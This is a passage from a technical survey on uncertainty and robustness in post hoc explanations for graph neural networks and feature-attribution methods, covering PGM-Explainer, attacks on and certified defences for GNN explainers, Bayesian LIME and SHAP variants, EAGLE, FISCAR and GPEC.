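In Vu and Thai's main illustration, the fitted network gives a 47.2% probability that the GNN assigns a node to the class "purple". Knowing the state of one neighbour raises this to 65.8%. The first figure estimates how often the GNN still classifies the node as purple when PGM-Explainer perturbs the graph at random, not the GNN's confidence in its prediction.

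The GNN is deterministic and the replacement features are fixed, so all the randomness comes from the choice of nodes to perturb. Suppose a GNN changes its prediction only when nodes A and B are both perturbed. Given that A is perturbed, the probability of a change equals the probability of perturbing B, which is 50% if $p=0.5$ and 10% if $p=0.1$. The GNN and the input are the same in both cases, and extra copies would only make each estimate more precise.

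The choice of $p$ can make the pairwise tests miss nodes that matter. Suppose a GNN checks whether two nodes have matching features. Perturbing one breaks the match, but perturbing both gives them the same average features and restores it. At $p=0.5$, the prediction changes half the time whether or not we perturb the first node, and the same is true of the second, so the tests would discard both. No perfect map exists for these records, so the proof doesn't cover this case.

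These probabilities also do not show whether the fitted network is right. In the worked example, the 80% comes from 320 changes in 400 copies, which gives a 95% credible interval of about 76% to 84% under a uniform prior. With 16 changes in 20 copies, PGM-Explainer would report the same 80%, but the interval would be about 58% to 92%.

The arrows are uncertain too. The BIC approximates the log-probability of the records under each network, so a difference of 6.7 means odds of about 800 to 1 against the extra arrow, if both networks were equally likely beforehand. On real records the margin may be far smaller. PGM-Explainer keeps only the network with the best score, so the user never sees how close the second-best score was. Even a full posterior over networks would describe only one trained GNN, and a retrained GNN could respond differently.

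### The original experiments

Vu and Thai compared PGM-Explainer with SHAP and with GNNExplainer, which searches for the small subgraph that best preserves the prediction. They used six synthetic data sets, each with small patterns of nodes attached to a larger graph, and trained GNNs to recognise each node's role in its pattern. The correct explanation for a node's prediction was the rest of its pattern. PGM-Explainer's accuracy ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 for SHAP and 0.61 to 0.95 for GNNExplainer. The GNNExplainer figures are its published results where those existed.

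PGM-Explainer led GNNExplainer by less than 0.01 on two of the six datasets. Its lead was largest on a dataset that Vu and Thai designed so that no single neighbour reveals a node's role, where PGM-Explainer scored 0.953, SHAP 0.741 and GNNExplainer 0.612. This result supports their argument about dependence, but they built the task to show it.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Nobody knew which neighbours influenced the GNNs' predictions of whether Bitcoin traders were trustworthy, so Vu and Thai counted an account in the explanation as wrong if it had not rated the trader or had rated the trader negatively. With three accounts per explanation, precision on the two trading platforms was 0.873 and 0.833 for PGM-Explainer, 0.537 and 0.607 for SHAP, and 0.375 and 0.385 for GNNExplainer. In another test, ten people rated explanations of 48 digit classifications and gave PGM-Explainer much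 higher scores than SHAP or a gradient method. Both tests measure whether an explanation looks sensible rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

A year later, *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) compared nine ways of explaining GNNs, including random selection. None did well on all four criteria, which covered faithfulness, stability and two kinds of fairness. Picking edges at random scored better on faithfulness than every real explainer.

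### Changing the explanation with two edges

An attacker can alter a graph by adding or deleting edges. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a social network that uses a GNN to detect malicious users. The explanation should point to a malicious user's links with other malicious accounts. If the user adds well-chosen links to ordinary people, the GNN may still flag the user, but the explanation may now implicate those people.

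Their attacker knows the explainer's loss function and the edges the explainer returned for the original graph, but not its internal settings. The attack must leave those edges in place, keep the GNN's prediction correct, stay within a budget of changed edges and preserve the overall pattern of connections. The stronger of their two versions approximates how the explainer learns its edge scores, then picks the changes that should most lower the scores of the edges it originally returned.

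Li and colleagues directly attacked three explainers: GNNExplainer; PGExplainer, which trains a network to produce edge scores; and GSAT, which learns random edge weights. The attack could change at most 2 edges on MUTAG, a set of molecules with 97 edges on average, and 10 edges on OGBN-Products, a network of Amazon purchases with about 126,000 edges. The table gives the share of the original explanation's edges that were missing from the explanation after the attack.

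| Explainer | MUTAG, random changes | MUTAG, attack | OGBN-Products, random changes | OGBN-Products, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6% | 64.8% | 21.1% | 42.2% |
| PGExplainer | 44.7% | 64.8% | 7.7% | 36.1% |
| GSAT | 26.1% | 69.9% | 11.9% | 31.9% |

Randomly changing two edges replaced between a quarter and almost half of the explanation on MUTAG. Some of that may be noise from the explainers, since GNNExplainer can return quite different edges when rerun on the same graph. The attack's effect is the gap between the columns, which is still large.

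Li and colleagues did not test PGM-Explainer, but they tried the altered graphs on four explainers that the attack had not targeted, and those explanations also changed. The most similar to PGM-Explainer was GraphSVX, a surrogate based on Shapley values, whose explanations lost 26% to 50% of their edges across six data sets. PGM-Explainer also depends on the GNN's outputs near the input, and a new edge can bring new nodes into that neighbourhood. There is no evident reason to expect it to resist the attack, but the experiment did not measure how much its explanations would change.

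In the concurrent paper *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full knowledge of the GNN and the explainer. They designed their attack for PGExplainer and found that it also worked on GNNExplainer, GradCAM and SubgraphX.

As with Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks on images, a changed explanation may still be correct, because the GNN may now be relying on the new edges. Li, Geisler and colleagues hypothesise that small changes that preserve the prediction very likely preserve the model's reasoning too. The share of replaced edges cannot show whether this is true, because it compares the two explanations only with each other, not with the GNN.

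### A guarantee by voting

Li, Pang and colleagues tried two simple defences against their attack, but neither worked well enough. The altered graphs were too similar to the originals to detect, and hiding the explainer's loss function weakened the attack without stopping it. Their later paper, *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025), introduces XGNNCert, which limits the damage any attack can do by splitting the graph into parts and taking a vote across them.

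A hash function turns the labels of an edge's two nodes into a fixed but arbitrary number, which assigns every possible edge to one of $T$ groups. Each group yields one subgraph containing the real edges in that group. These subgraphs alone are too sparse to explain, so XGNNCert adds to each one all possible edges, real or not, from about 30% of the other groups. If an attacker adds or deletes an edge, only the subgraph built from that edge's group changes, because every other subgraph includes or omits the edge regardless of whether it is in the real graph.

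The GNN classifies each subgraph, and the most common class becomes the final prediction. An ordinary explainer then scores the edges of each subgraph that was assigned that class. An edge receives a vote each time its score is in roughly the top 30%, and the $k$ real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

Suppose 70 subgraphs vote 50 to 20 for a class. Each changed edge can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two, so 14 changes cannot reverse the result. A similar calculation applies to the explanation. A five-edge explanation keeps at least two of its edges unless four edges from outside it overtake its second-strongest edge. If that edge has 40 votes and the fourth-strongest outside edge has 25, counting absent edges the attacker might add, 7 changes cannot close the lead of 15. The guarantee for this graph therefore covers 7 changes,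 the smaller of the two numbers. It holds with certainty, whereas certificates from Gaussian noise hold with high probability.

On synthetic graphs where the correct explanation was a five-edge "house" pattern, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two of the five edges would remain after any changes, up to an average limit of 6.2. An attacker could still replace the other three. In tests against the 2024 attack with two changed edges, only 0% to 7.4% of the explanation changed, compared with 48% to 84% for V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee.

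The drawback is lower explanation quality when there is no attack. The next table shows the share of returned edges that belong to the correct explanation, with PGExplainer as the explainer and 70 subgraphs.

| Data set | PGExplainer alone | With XGNNCert |
|---|---|---|
| House (synthetic) | 0.740 | 0.725 |
| Diamond (synthetic) | 0.745 | 0.729 |
| Wheel (synthetic) | 0.629 | 0.571 |
| Benzene (real) | 0.552 | 0.468 |
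| FC (real) | 0.531 | 0.373 |

Li and colleagues describe the accuracy as close to the original, which is fair for the first two sets but not for FC, where the loss is 16 percentage points. Using 50 subgraphs reduces the loss on FC to 8 points, but fewer subgraphs generally mean a weaker guarantee. The GNN's own accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.5 points, and the explainer has to run up to 70 times per graph.

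The guarantee covers changes to edges, but not changes to node features or retraining. It does not ensure that the original explanation is correct. It also requires an explainer that scores edges, so PGM-Explainer, which returns a network over nodes, would need to be adapted first.

### Later work on uncertainty

A certificate bounds the worst case but does not measure how far a user can trust a particular edge. Thapa Magar, Shakya and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Relational Explanations*, used a graphical model to estimate this. They generated simplified variants of the input graph, ran GNNExplainer on each and fitted a factor graph, which is similar to a Bayesian network but has no arrows, to the explanations. They then added the original explanation to the factor graph and measured how much the probabilities changed. In statistical tests, the resulting estimates were more reliable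 than GNNExplainer's own scores. The estimates reflect variation between similar inputs, with the GNN's weights held fixed.

*QGraphLIME* (2025), a method for GNNs that run on quantum computers, fits many surrogates to perturbed graphs and reports how often each node or edge ranks as important. It also uses a standard inequality to calculate how many surrogates are enough. With $n\ge\ln(2/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$ surrogates, it can estimate a cumulative distribution to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. An error of 0.1 with 95% confidence requires 185 surrogates. This bound covers only sampling error.

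*Is Your Explanation Reliable* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses data shift by training a second model to give each edge of an explanation a confidence between 0 and 1. During training, an edge with confidence 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight and takes the other 10% from random noise. The blended graph still has to predict the label, which discourages low confidence in edges that matter. The paper reports better explanations and confidence scores that tracked explanation quality. But the score is not a posterior probability, and the model that produces it may be unreliable on graphs unlike its training data.

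Retraining a GNN can also change its explanations. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied GNNs that produce their own explanations and found that models trained from different random seeds gave inconsistent ones. They traced this to the weak training penalty for long explanations, which leaves in redundant edges that vary from seed to seed. One possible remedy is to combine several explanations, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures* that the combined explanations can contradict each other.

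A review of GNNs for brain scans, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), still listed a full posterior over explanations as a goal for future models in October 2026. For a graph $G$ with prediction $y$, it would be

$$p(M\mid G,y)=\int p(M\mid G,y,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta ,$$

where $M$ holds the attributions of the nodes and edges, $\theta$ the GNN's weights and $\mathcal{D}$ the training data. The first factor is the uncertainty that remains when the weights are fixed, such as noise from a limited number of perturbed copies. The second is the posterior over the weights. The review considers such intervals essential before anyone uses these explanations to guide brain surgery.

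## BayesLIME and BayesSHAP: credible intervals for feature importance

LIME and KernelSHAP, like PGM-Explainer, return one answer with no margin of error. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, LIME's scores with 100 perturbed inputs contradicted its scores with 2,000. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which make the regression inside both methods Bayesian so that each score comes with a credible interval. With 100 perturbations, the intervals for this defendant overlapped, so a user could see that the top feature was still undecided. With 2,000, the intervals were narrow enough to show that the defendant's sex mattered most.

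### The model behind the intervals

Let $z$ be the on-off list for one perturbation, as in LIME. The surrogate treats the model's output $y$ as

$$y=\phi^{\top}z+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right),$$

where $\phi$ holds the importances and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives to $z$. In BayesLIME this weight falls with distance from the input $x$. A perturbation with a weight of 0.1 has ten times the error variance of one with a weight of 1, so the surrogate can miss distant points by more.

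The term $\epsilon$ is the gap between a linear surrogate and a model that may be nonlinear. Most models always give the same output for the same input, so this gap isn't measurement noise, but the method treats it as random.

The priors are

$$\phi\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\sigma_0^2).$$

The second prior has the same effect as $n_0$ earlier observations with an average squared error of $\sigma_0^2$. Slack and colleagues set both numbers close to zero, so that the new data decide. The priors are conjugate, which means that the posterior has the same form as the prior and a short formula gives it exactly:

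$$\phi\mid\sigma^2,Z,Y\sim\mathcal{N}(\hat\phi,\,V\sigma^2),\qquad V=(Z^{\top}\Pi Z+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat\phi=VZ^{\top}\Pi Y .$$

$Z$ has one row per perturbation, $Y$ lists the model's outputs, and $\Pi$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights. The posterior for $\sigma^2$ is again a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, centred near $s^2$, the surrogate's weighted average squared error plus a small term from the prior. The formula for $\hat\phi$ is ordinary weighted least squares with a slight pull towards zero. Given the same perturbations and weights, BayesLIME therefore returns the same scores as LIME, and BayesSHAP the same scores as KernelSHAP, with the Bayesian treatment adding only the spread around each score.

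The user receives two measures of uncertainty: a credible interval for each feature's importance and a summary of the error term $\epsilon$. The posterior of $\epsilon$ is a bell-shaped curve (a Student's t distribution) centred on zero, which Slack and colleagues summarise by its height at zero, written $P(\epsilon=0)$. A tall, narrow peak means that the surrogate follows the model closely.

The credit model from earlier, $f(a,b)=2a+b+4ab$, shows that the credible interval can narrow while the surrogate's error stays the same. If all four combinations of debt and missed payment have a weight of 1 and the surrogate has a constant term, the best linear fit is $-1+4a+3b$, which misses every combination by exactly 1. With 100 random perturbations, the 95% interval for debt is about 4 ± 0.39. With 10,000, it is about 4 ± 0.04. The surrogate's typical error is 1 in both cases.

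### How many more perturbations

An on-off feature that is on half the time has a variance of ¼, so in a regression on $N$ perturbations the variance of its coefficient is roughly $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. Slack and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. The user starts with $S$ seed perturbations, measures $s_S^2$ and $\bar\pi_S$, and calculates how many more are necessary:

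$$G=\frac{4s_S^2}{\bar\pi_S\,\big[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big]^2}-S .$$

$W$ is the width the user wants and $\alpha$ is the confidence level. For 95%, $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 1.96.

Suppose 200 seed perturbations give a weighted error of 0.05 and an average weight of 0.5, and we want $W=0.05$ at the 95% level. Then $W/1.96$ is 0.0255, and its square is 0.00065. Dividing 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 by 0.5 × 0.00065 gives about 615 perturbations in total, so we need about 415 more.

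Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the credible interval, but their formula makes it 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the full width. The 615 perturbations therefore give an interval of plus or minus 0.05 around the score. An interval with a full width of 0.05 would require $W=0.025$, and so about 2,259 additional perturbations instead of 415.

The rule also assumes that the error measured on the seeds stays about the same as more perturbations are added. In a test on 100 images of the handwritten digit 4, the interval widths obtained were close to those requested. The number of perturbations ranged from 200 to 5,000 per image at the loosest setting and reached 20,000 at tighter ones. A fixed default would therefore waste queries on some images and stop too early on others. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) provides confidence intervals and an automatic sample size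 for KernelSHAP without the Bayesian model.

### Focused sampling

Thousands of queries are expensive if the model is large. Focused sampling tries to spend them where the surrogate has most to learn. For any candidate perturbation $z$, the surrogate has a predictive variance,

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat y(z))=(z^{\top}Vz+1)\,s^2\,\frac{N}{N-2},$$

which the program can calculate before it queries the model on $z$. After fitting the seeds, it generates a pool of candidates, calculates the variance of each, and draws a batch at random with a preference for high variances. It queries the model on that batch, refits the surrogate and repeats.

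On photographs of French bulldogs, the measure of fit settled within a couple of hundred queries under focused sampling, compared with more than 1,000 under random sampling. The advantage was smaller when Slack and colleagues measured the distance to a reference explanation fitted to 10,000 random perturbations. Focused sampling came within 0.1 of it after 300 queries, and random sampling after about 450. Overall, they report that focused sampling is up to twice as fast.

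### The experiments

Slack and colleagues used four datasets: COMPAS (6,172 defendants), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), MNIST digits, and ImageNet photographs of corn, broccoli, French bulldogs and scuba divers. The models were random forests for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

The calibration tests measured how often a 95% interval calculated from 100 perturbations contained the score from 10,000 perturbations. For BayesLIME, the share ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% across the 13 tests. For BayesSHAP, it ranged from 87.9% to 98.4% and was below 92% in six tests. These results depend on weak priors. On one digit, a strong prior belief that the surrogate fits almost perfectly reduced BayesLIME's coverage to 72.2%, while strong priors favoring large errors raised it to 100%.

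The next experiment measured stability as the largest change in the explanation among nearby inputs, relative to the change in the input. The Bayesian versions were 53% more stable on average than the originals, though BayesSHAP showed no significant difference on German Credit. Slack and colleagues used focused sampling in this comparison. BayesLIME adds an interval to each score but returns the same scores as LIME from the same perturbations, so the gain must come from how focused sampling picks the perturbations or from other differences between the programs.

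Other researchers found no such gain when they reran the methods on a single input. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, reported a standard deviation across reruns of 0.031 for BayesLIME and 0.014 for LIME on a diabetes data set, and 0.088 and 0.004 on synthetic data. But some of their rank-based measures favoured BayesLIME, and their figure for KernelSHAP on the synthetic data is about $10^{45}$, which looks like a numerical failure, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, compared the top five features across reruns on six data sets. They found BayesLIME about as consistent as LIME overall, slightly more so on images and slightly less so on most tabular data sets.

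Slack and colleagues asked 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science to identify handwritten digits after masking the features that BayesLIME or LIME ranked as most important. The better the explanation, the harder the masked digits should be to identify. For each image, the team generated explanations with different numbers of perturbations and kept the one with the best $P(\epsilon=0)$ for BayesLIME, or the best fidelity score for LIME. The participants were wrong 30.7% of the time with BayesLIME's features masked and 25.7% with LIME's. The study therefore supports $P(\epsilon=0)$ as a way to choose between explanations. However, the participants never saw a credible interval, and the features that help a person recognise a digit may not be the ones the network uses.

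### What the interval covers

The calibration test compared the surrogate with itself, because the "true" score was the score of the same linear surrogate, with the same weights, after more perturbations. Slack and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that, as the number of perturbations grows, the uncertainty in the importances goes to zero while the error term still includes the surrogate's bias. In the credit example, the interval for debt narrows around 4 even though the surrogate is wrong by 1 everywhere. A narrow interval means that more sampling would barely change the score, which may still describe the model poorly.

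Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, used a stricter test. They replaced the model with a formula whose gradients they could calculate exactly, then checked how often the intervals contained the true gradient. Their own method, which refits the surrogate on many random subsets of the nearby points and uses the spread of the results, gave a better trade-off between width and coverage than existing Bayesian intervals. They attribute the Bayesian intervals' worse trade-off to misspecification. A local surrogate usually has the wrong shape, and a method that treats the misfit as independent noise doesn't account for the resulting bias. The test was harder than ordinary use because the explainers had only a fixed set of inputs and outputs and couldn't query the model closer to the input.

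The interval also doesn't account for the choice of neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues separated three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random sampling, the size of the neighbourhood, and differences in how well explanations work from one input to another. BayesLIME's importance intervals cover only the sampling. For the same applicant and credit model, BayesLIME with the earlier weights ($\varepsilon=\tfrac12$) would converge to a debt score of 4.67 and BayesSHAP to 4. Each method's interval would shrink to almost no width and exclude the other method's score.

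A small change to the input can also reverse an explanation while its credible intervals stay narrow. For example, suppose a model outputs the larger of two numerical features, and BayesLIME explains it at (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), sampling feature values within 0.01 of each input. Around the first input, the output always equals the first feature, so the importance scores are 1 and 0. Around the second, they are 0 and 1. The linear surrogate fits perfectly in both places, so the widths of the importance intervals and the error term shrink to zero. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) compares BayesLIME and BayesSHAP with a method that adds uncertainty from nearby decision boundaries.

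The interval also does not account for data shift or uncertainty about the explained model's weights. In the recession example, BayesSHAP would have given a very narrow interval around 4 before the lender updated the reference data and another around 2 afterwards.

### BayLIME: putting earlier knowledge into the prior

Slack and colleagues kept the prior weak. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, independently developed a Bayesian LIME for the opposite purpose, which was to bring outside knowledge into the explanation. With a single standardised feature and equal weights $w$, the posterior mean is

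$$\mu_n=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\beta .$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the prior guess, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ new perturbations, $\lambda$ is the confidence in that guess, and $\alpha$ is the precision of the new data, the inverse of its error variance. The prior counts as $\lambda$ earlier data points. It can come from explanations of similar inputs, from another explanation method, or from a tool that inspects the model for known faults.

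In repeated runs on house-price data, BayLIME without an informative prior was indistinguishable from LIME. With an informative prior, its rankings agreed more from run to run and changed less when the researchers varied the width of the neighbourhood. Some of this stability follows from the formula, because every run uses the same prior. With very few perturbations, the prior almost entirely determines the rankings, so the runs agree closely even though the method has learned little about the model. As the number of perturbations $n$ grows, agreement can fall before it rises again.

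Zhao and colleagues also tested faithfulness on image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that forces a particular output, so the correct explanation was the pattern's location. The prior came from Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector that was often inaccurate. They scored each explanation by dividing the overlap between the highlighted region and the true pattern by the total area the two covered.

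| Method | Overlap on BadNet | Overlap on TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

BayLIME did best on both, though by only 0.02 and 0.04. The result on BadNet improved even though the detector's own overlap was zero. In the example Zhao and colleagues show, the detector's region missed the pattern but was very close to it.

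A bad prior does more damage than a weak one. Suppose the perturbations alone give a score of 4, the prior guess is 1, $\lambda$ is 200, and there are 100 perturbations, each with $\alpha w=1$. The posterior mean is then 2. Its precision is 300 instead of 100 because the method counts the prior as data, so the wrong estimate has a 95% interval of about 2 ± 0.11, narrower than the 4 ± 0.20 that the perturbations alone would give. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but they reply that every Bayesian method depends on its evidence and that a user should drop a prior only when there is proof against it. That seems too generous to priors taken from similar inputs, since they also say there is no rigorous way to decide what counts as similar.

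### EAGLE: choosing perturbations by information gain

Focused sampling favours perturbations with a high predictive variance, wherever they are. But a distant perturbation has a low weight in the regression, so its answer teaches the surrogate little. Chugh and colleagues correct this in EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations), which picks the perturbations expected to reduce the uncertainty about $\phi$ the most. They show that, for one perturbation at a time, this means maximising

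$$\pi_x(z)\;z^{\top}Vz .$$

If a distant candidate has $z^{\top}Vz=0.4$ and a weight of 0.1, and a close one has $z^{\top}Vz=0.2$ and a weight of 0.8, focused sampling selects the distant candidate. EAGLE's scores are 0.04 for the distant candidate and 0.16 for the close one, so it selects the close one, which yields almost four times as much information.

The next table shows how far the top five features agreed between reruns, where 1 means that every run selected the same five.

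| Data set | LIME | BayesLIME | BayLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.631 | 0.678 | 0.775 |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.648 | 0.785 |
| MNIST | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.720 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.755 | 0.739 | 0.825 |

EAGLE had the best result of the nine methods compared on four data sets. Tilia, which uses a small decision tree as its surrogate, scored 0.834 on COMPAS, and GLIME, which samples only close to the input, scored 0.920 on ImageNet.

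EAGLE also needed fewer queries than BayesLIME. It shrank the posterior as much with 310 to 390 perturbations as BayesLIME did with 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. To match BayesLIME's consistency in the signs and ranks of the scores, it needed 60 to 240, or 52% to 88% fewer. Choosing perturbations takes time, though. With 500 perturbations on COMPAS, an explanation took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. The extra time is worthwhile only if each query is slow or costs money.

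The measure of how far the posterior shrinks uses the matrix $V$, which depends on the perturbations and their weights but not on the model's outputs. EAGLE's selection rule uses the same quantities, so given the same candidates, it would choose the same perturbations for a smooth model and a jagged one. It therefore cannot direct extra queries to where the surrogate fits badly.

Chugh and colleagues also prove that the number of queries EAGLE needs grows in proportion to the number of features and to the inverse square of the permitted error. The proof assumes that the model is linear near the input, apart from Gaussian noise. In two examples, EAGLE's credible intervals were narrower than those of BayesLIME and BayLIME, but the experiments did not check whether EAGLE's intervals contained the right value as often as they should. If the surrogate has the wrong shape, a narrower interval may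 just be a tighter range around a biased score.

### Models built to mislead the explainer

LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs, called perturbations, that may not resemble real ones. Someone can hide a model's bias by making it behave acceptably on the artificial inputs while it discriminates on real ones. The explanation then reflects the acceptable behaviour. Slack and his three co-authors had demonstrated this problem in earlier work with Emily Jia, and they acknowledge that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are probably vulnerable too if they use the same perturbations. More queries would only narrow the interval around a misleading score. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) proposed a defence that looks for unusual behaviour in the model's answers. It detected such models on several real data sets while keeping the explanations faithful.

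Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos (2026), in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, look for a sign of deception in how much an explanation's quality varies between runs. Their framework, FISCAR, reduces each explanation to one number. It ranks the features by the size of their scores, then reveals them to the model one by one, starting with the most important and averaging over background data for the rest. The number is the sum of the squared gaps between the full prediction and each partial one:

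$$V=\sum_{m=1}^{d}\big[f(x)-f_{\text{top }m}(x)\big]^2 .$$

This $V$ is unrelated to the matrix above. For the credit applicant with both problems, the full score is 7. If the explanation ranks debt first, revealing debt alone gives 2, which leaves a gap of 5. Revealing both features closes the gap, so $V=25$. If the explanation ranks the missed payment first, $V=36$. A lower $V$ means that the top features recover more of the prediction. If an explainer's ranking flips between runs, $V$ will jump between 25 and 36.

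FISCAR has a Bayesian part and a detector that doesn't use the Bayesian posterior. The Bayesian part reruns the explainer and models the values of $V$ with an inverse gamma distribution, whose two parameters it estimates by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It then reports the shortest range expected to contain 95% of future values. In examples from three regression data sets, the range was wider when Tang and colleagues made the explainer noisier, for instance by giving LIME only 10% of its background data. The same pattern held across all test inputs, but that comparison took the ranges directly from 100 reruns, without the Bayesian model. Like BayesLIME's interval, the range reflects the explainer's randomness. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the inverse gamma distribution is only an approximation, since it ignores correlations between the partial predictions.

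The detector reruns the explainer 20 times on an input and raises an alarm if the sample variance of $V$ across these runs exceeds a threshold. A model that switches between two behaviours tends to give less regular partial predictions, which makes $V$ vary more. Tang and colleagues chose the threshold on 10% of the test inputs and evaluated it on the rest. The baseline checked whether the sensitive feature, race in COMPAS or gender in German Credit, was among the explanation's top three features.

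| Data set and explainer | Top-three check | FISCAR |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 14.6% | 96.9% |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 70.5% | 97.6% |
| German Credit, LIME | 2.2% | 100% |
| German Credit, SHAP | 25.6% | 83.9% |

These figures are the shares of inputs on which each method detected the misleading model. The results don't include false alarms, so the figures are hard to interpret. A threshold of zero would also score close to 100%, because it would flag practically every model, honest or not. A separate comparison provides better evidence, since the average variance was higher for the misleading model than for an honest one in all four cases, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. How much the two groups overlap remains unknown.

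The threshold is also hard to set. Tang and colleagues could tune it because they had built both the honest and the misleading models, whereas an auditor would usually have one model and not know which kind it is. $V$ can also vary for an honest model if the model is complicated near the input or the explainer uses too few samples. The experiments did not include an attacker who knew about the detector and designed the model to keep $V$ steady.

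## GPEC: uncertainty from the shape of the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another. Where the boundary winds, two nearly identical inputs can get very different attributions, even if the explainer's scores for each input don't change from run to run. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues illustrate this in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* with two patients who have similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis. The gradient ranks cholesterol first for one patient and sodium first for the other. With a smoother boundary, the two explanations are more alike.

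Intervals for sampling error, like those of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, do not capture this difference. Hill and colleagues' GPEC (Gaussian Process Explanation UnCertainty) also accounts for uncertainty from the shape of the decision boundary. It works with any classifier and any explainer that gives each feature a score.

### Treating attributions as data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and a formula called a kernel, $k(x,x')$, sets the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. When the kernel value is high, we can infer a lot about the function's value at $x'$ from its value at $x$. Once we have observed the function at some inputs, we can compute a mean and a variance for its value at any other input.

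GPEC runs the explainer on $N$ inputs and treats the score of feature $d$ for input $X_n$ as a noisy observation of an unknown function $\mathcal{H}_d$:

$$E_{n,d}=\mathcal{H}_d(X_n)+\eta_{n,d},\qquad \eta_{n,d}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{n,d}^2).$$

The term $\eta$ is the explainer's own noise. Its variance can come from BayesLIME, BayesSHAP or repeated runs of another explainer, and it is zero for a deterministic method. The uncertainty at a new input $x^*$ is

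$$\mathbb{V}_d[x^*]=k(x^*,x^*)-k_*^{\top}\,(K+\Sigma_d)^{-1}\,k_* ,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values among the $N$ explained inputs, $k_*$ holds those between them and $x^*$, and $\Sigma_d$ is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances. The first term is the uncertainty before we see any explanations. The second is the amount that the $N$ explanations remove, which is smaller if they are noisy or have low kernel values with $x^*$.

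This formula does not include the attribution scores, so GPEC uses the boundary and the noise to estimate how much attributions should vary, without measuring how much they do. All features share one kernel, so two features of the same input have different uncertainties only if the explainer is noisier for one of them.

### Distance along the boundary

An ordinary kernel depends on the straight-line distance between two inputs. GPEC's kernel uses $d_{\text{geo}}(m,m')$, the length of the shortest path along the boundary between two boundary points $m$ and $m'$. Most inputs do not lie on the boundary, so GPEC represents each one by a weighted collection of boundary points:

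$$q(m\mid x)\propto e^{-\rho\lVert x-m\rVert^2}\,p(m),$$

$$k(x,x')=\iint e^{-\lambda d_{\text{geo}}(m,m')}\,q(m\mid x)\,q(m'\mid x')\,dm\,dm' .$$

Here $p(m)$ is the distribution from which GPEC samples boundary points, $\rho$ sets how quickly a point's weight falls with its distance from the input, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance along the boundary. Hill and colleagues call this the weighted exponential geodesic kernel. GPEC replaces the integrals with sums over the sampled boundary points. It estimates path lengths by linking the samples into a graph and finding the shortest routes through it.

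For example, suppose a model classifies patients A and B as healthy, and we have explained A but not B. Let $\lambda=1$, and let $\rho$ be so large that only the nearest boundary point counts. The boundary points nearest to A and B are 0.2 apart. If the boundary is a straight line, the kernel value is $e^{-0.2}=0.82$. With no noise, the variance for B is $1-0.82^2=0.33$, compared with 1 if we had no explanations.

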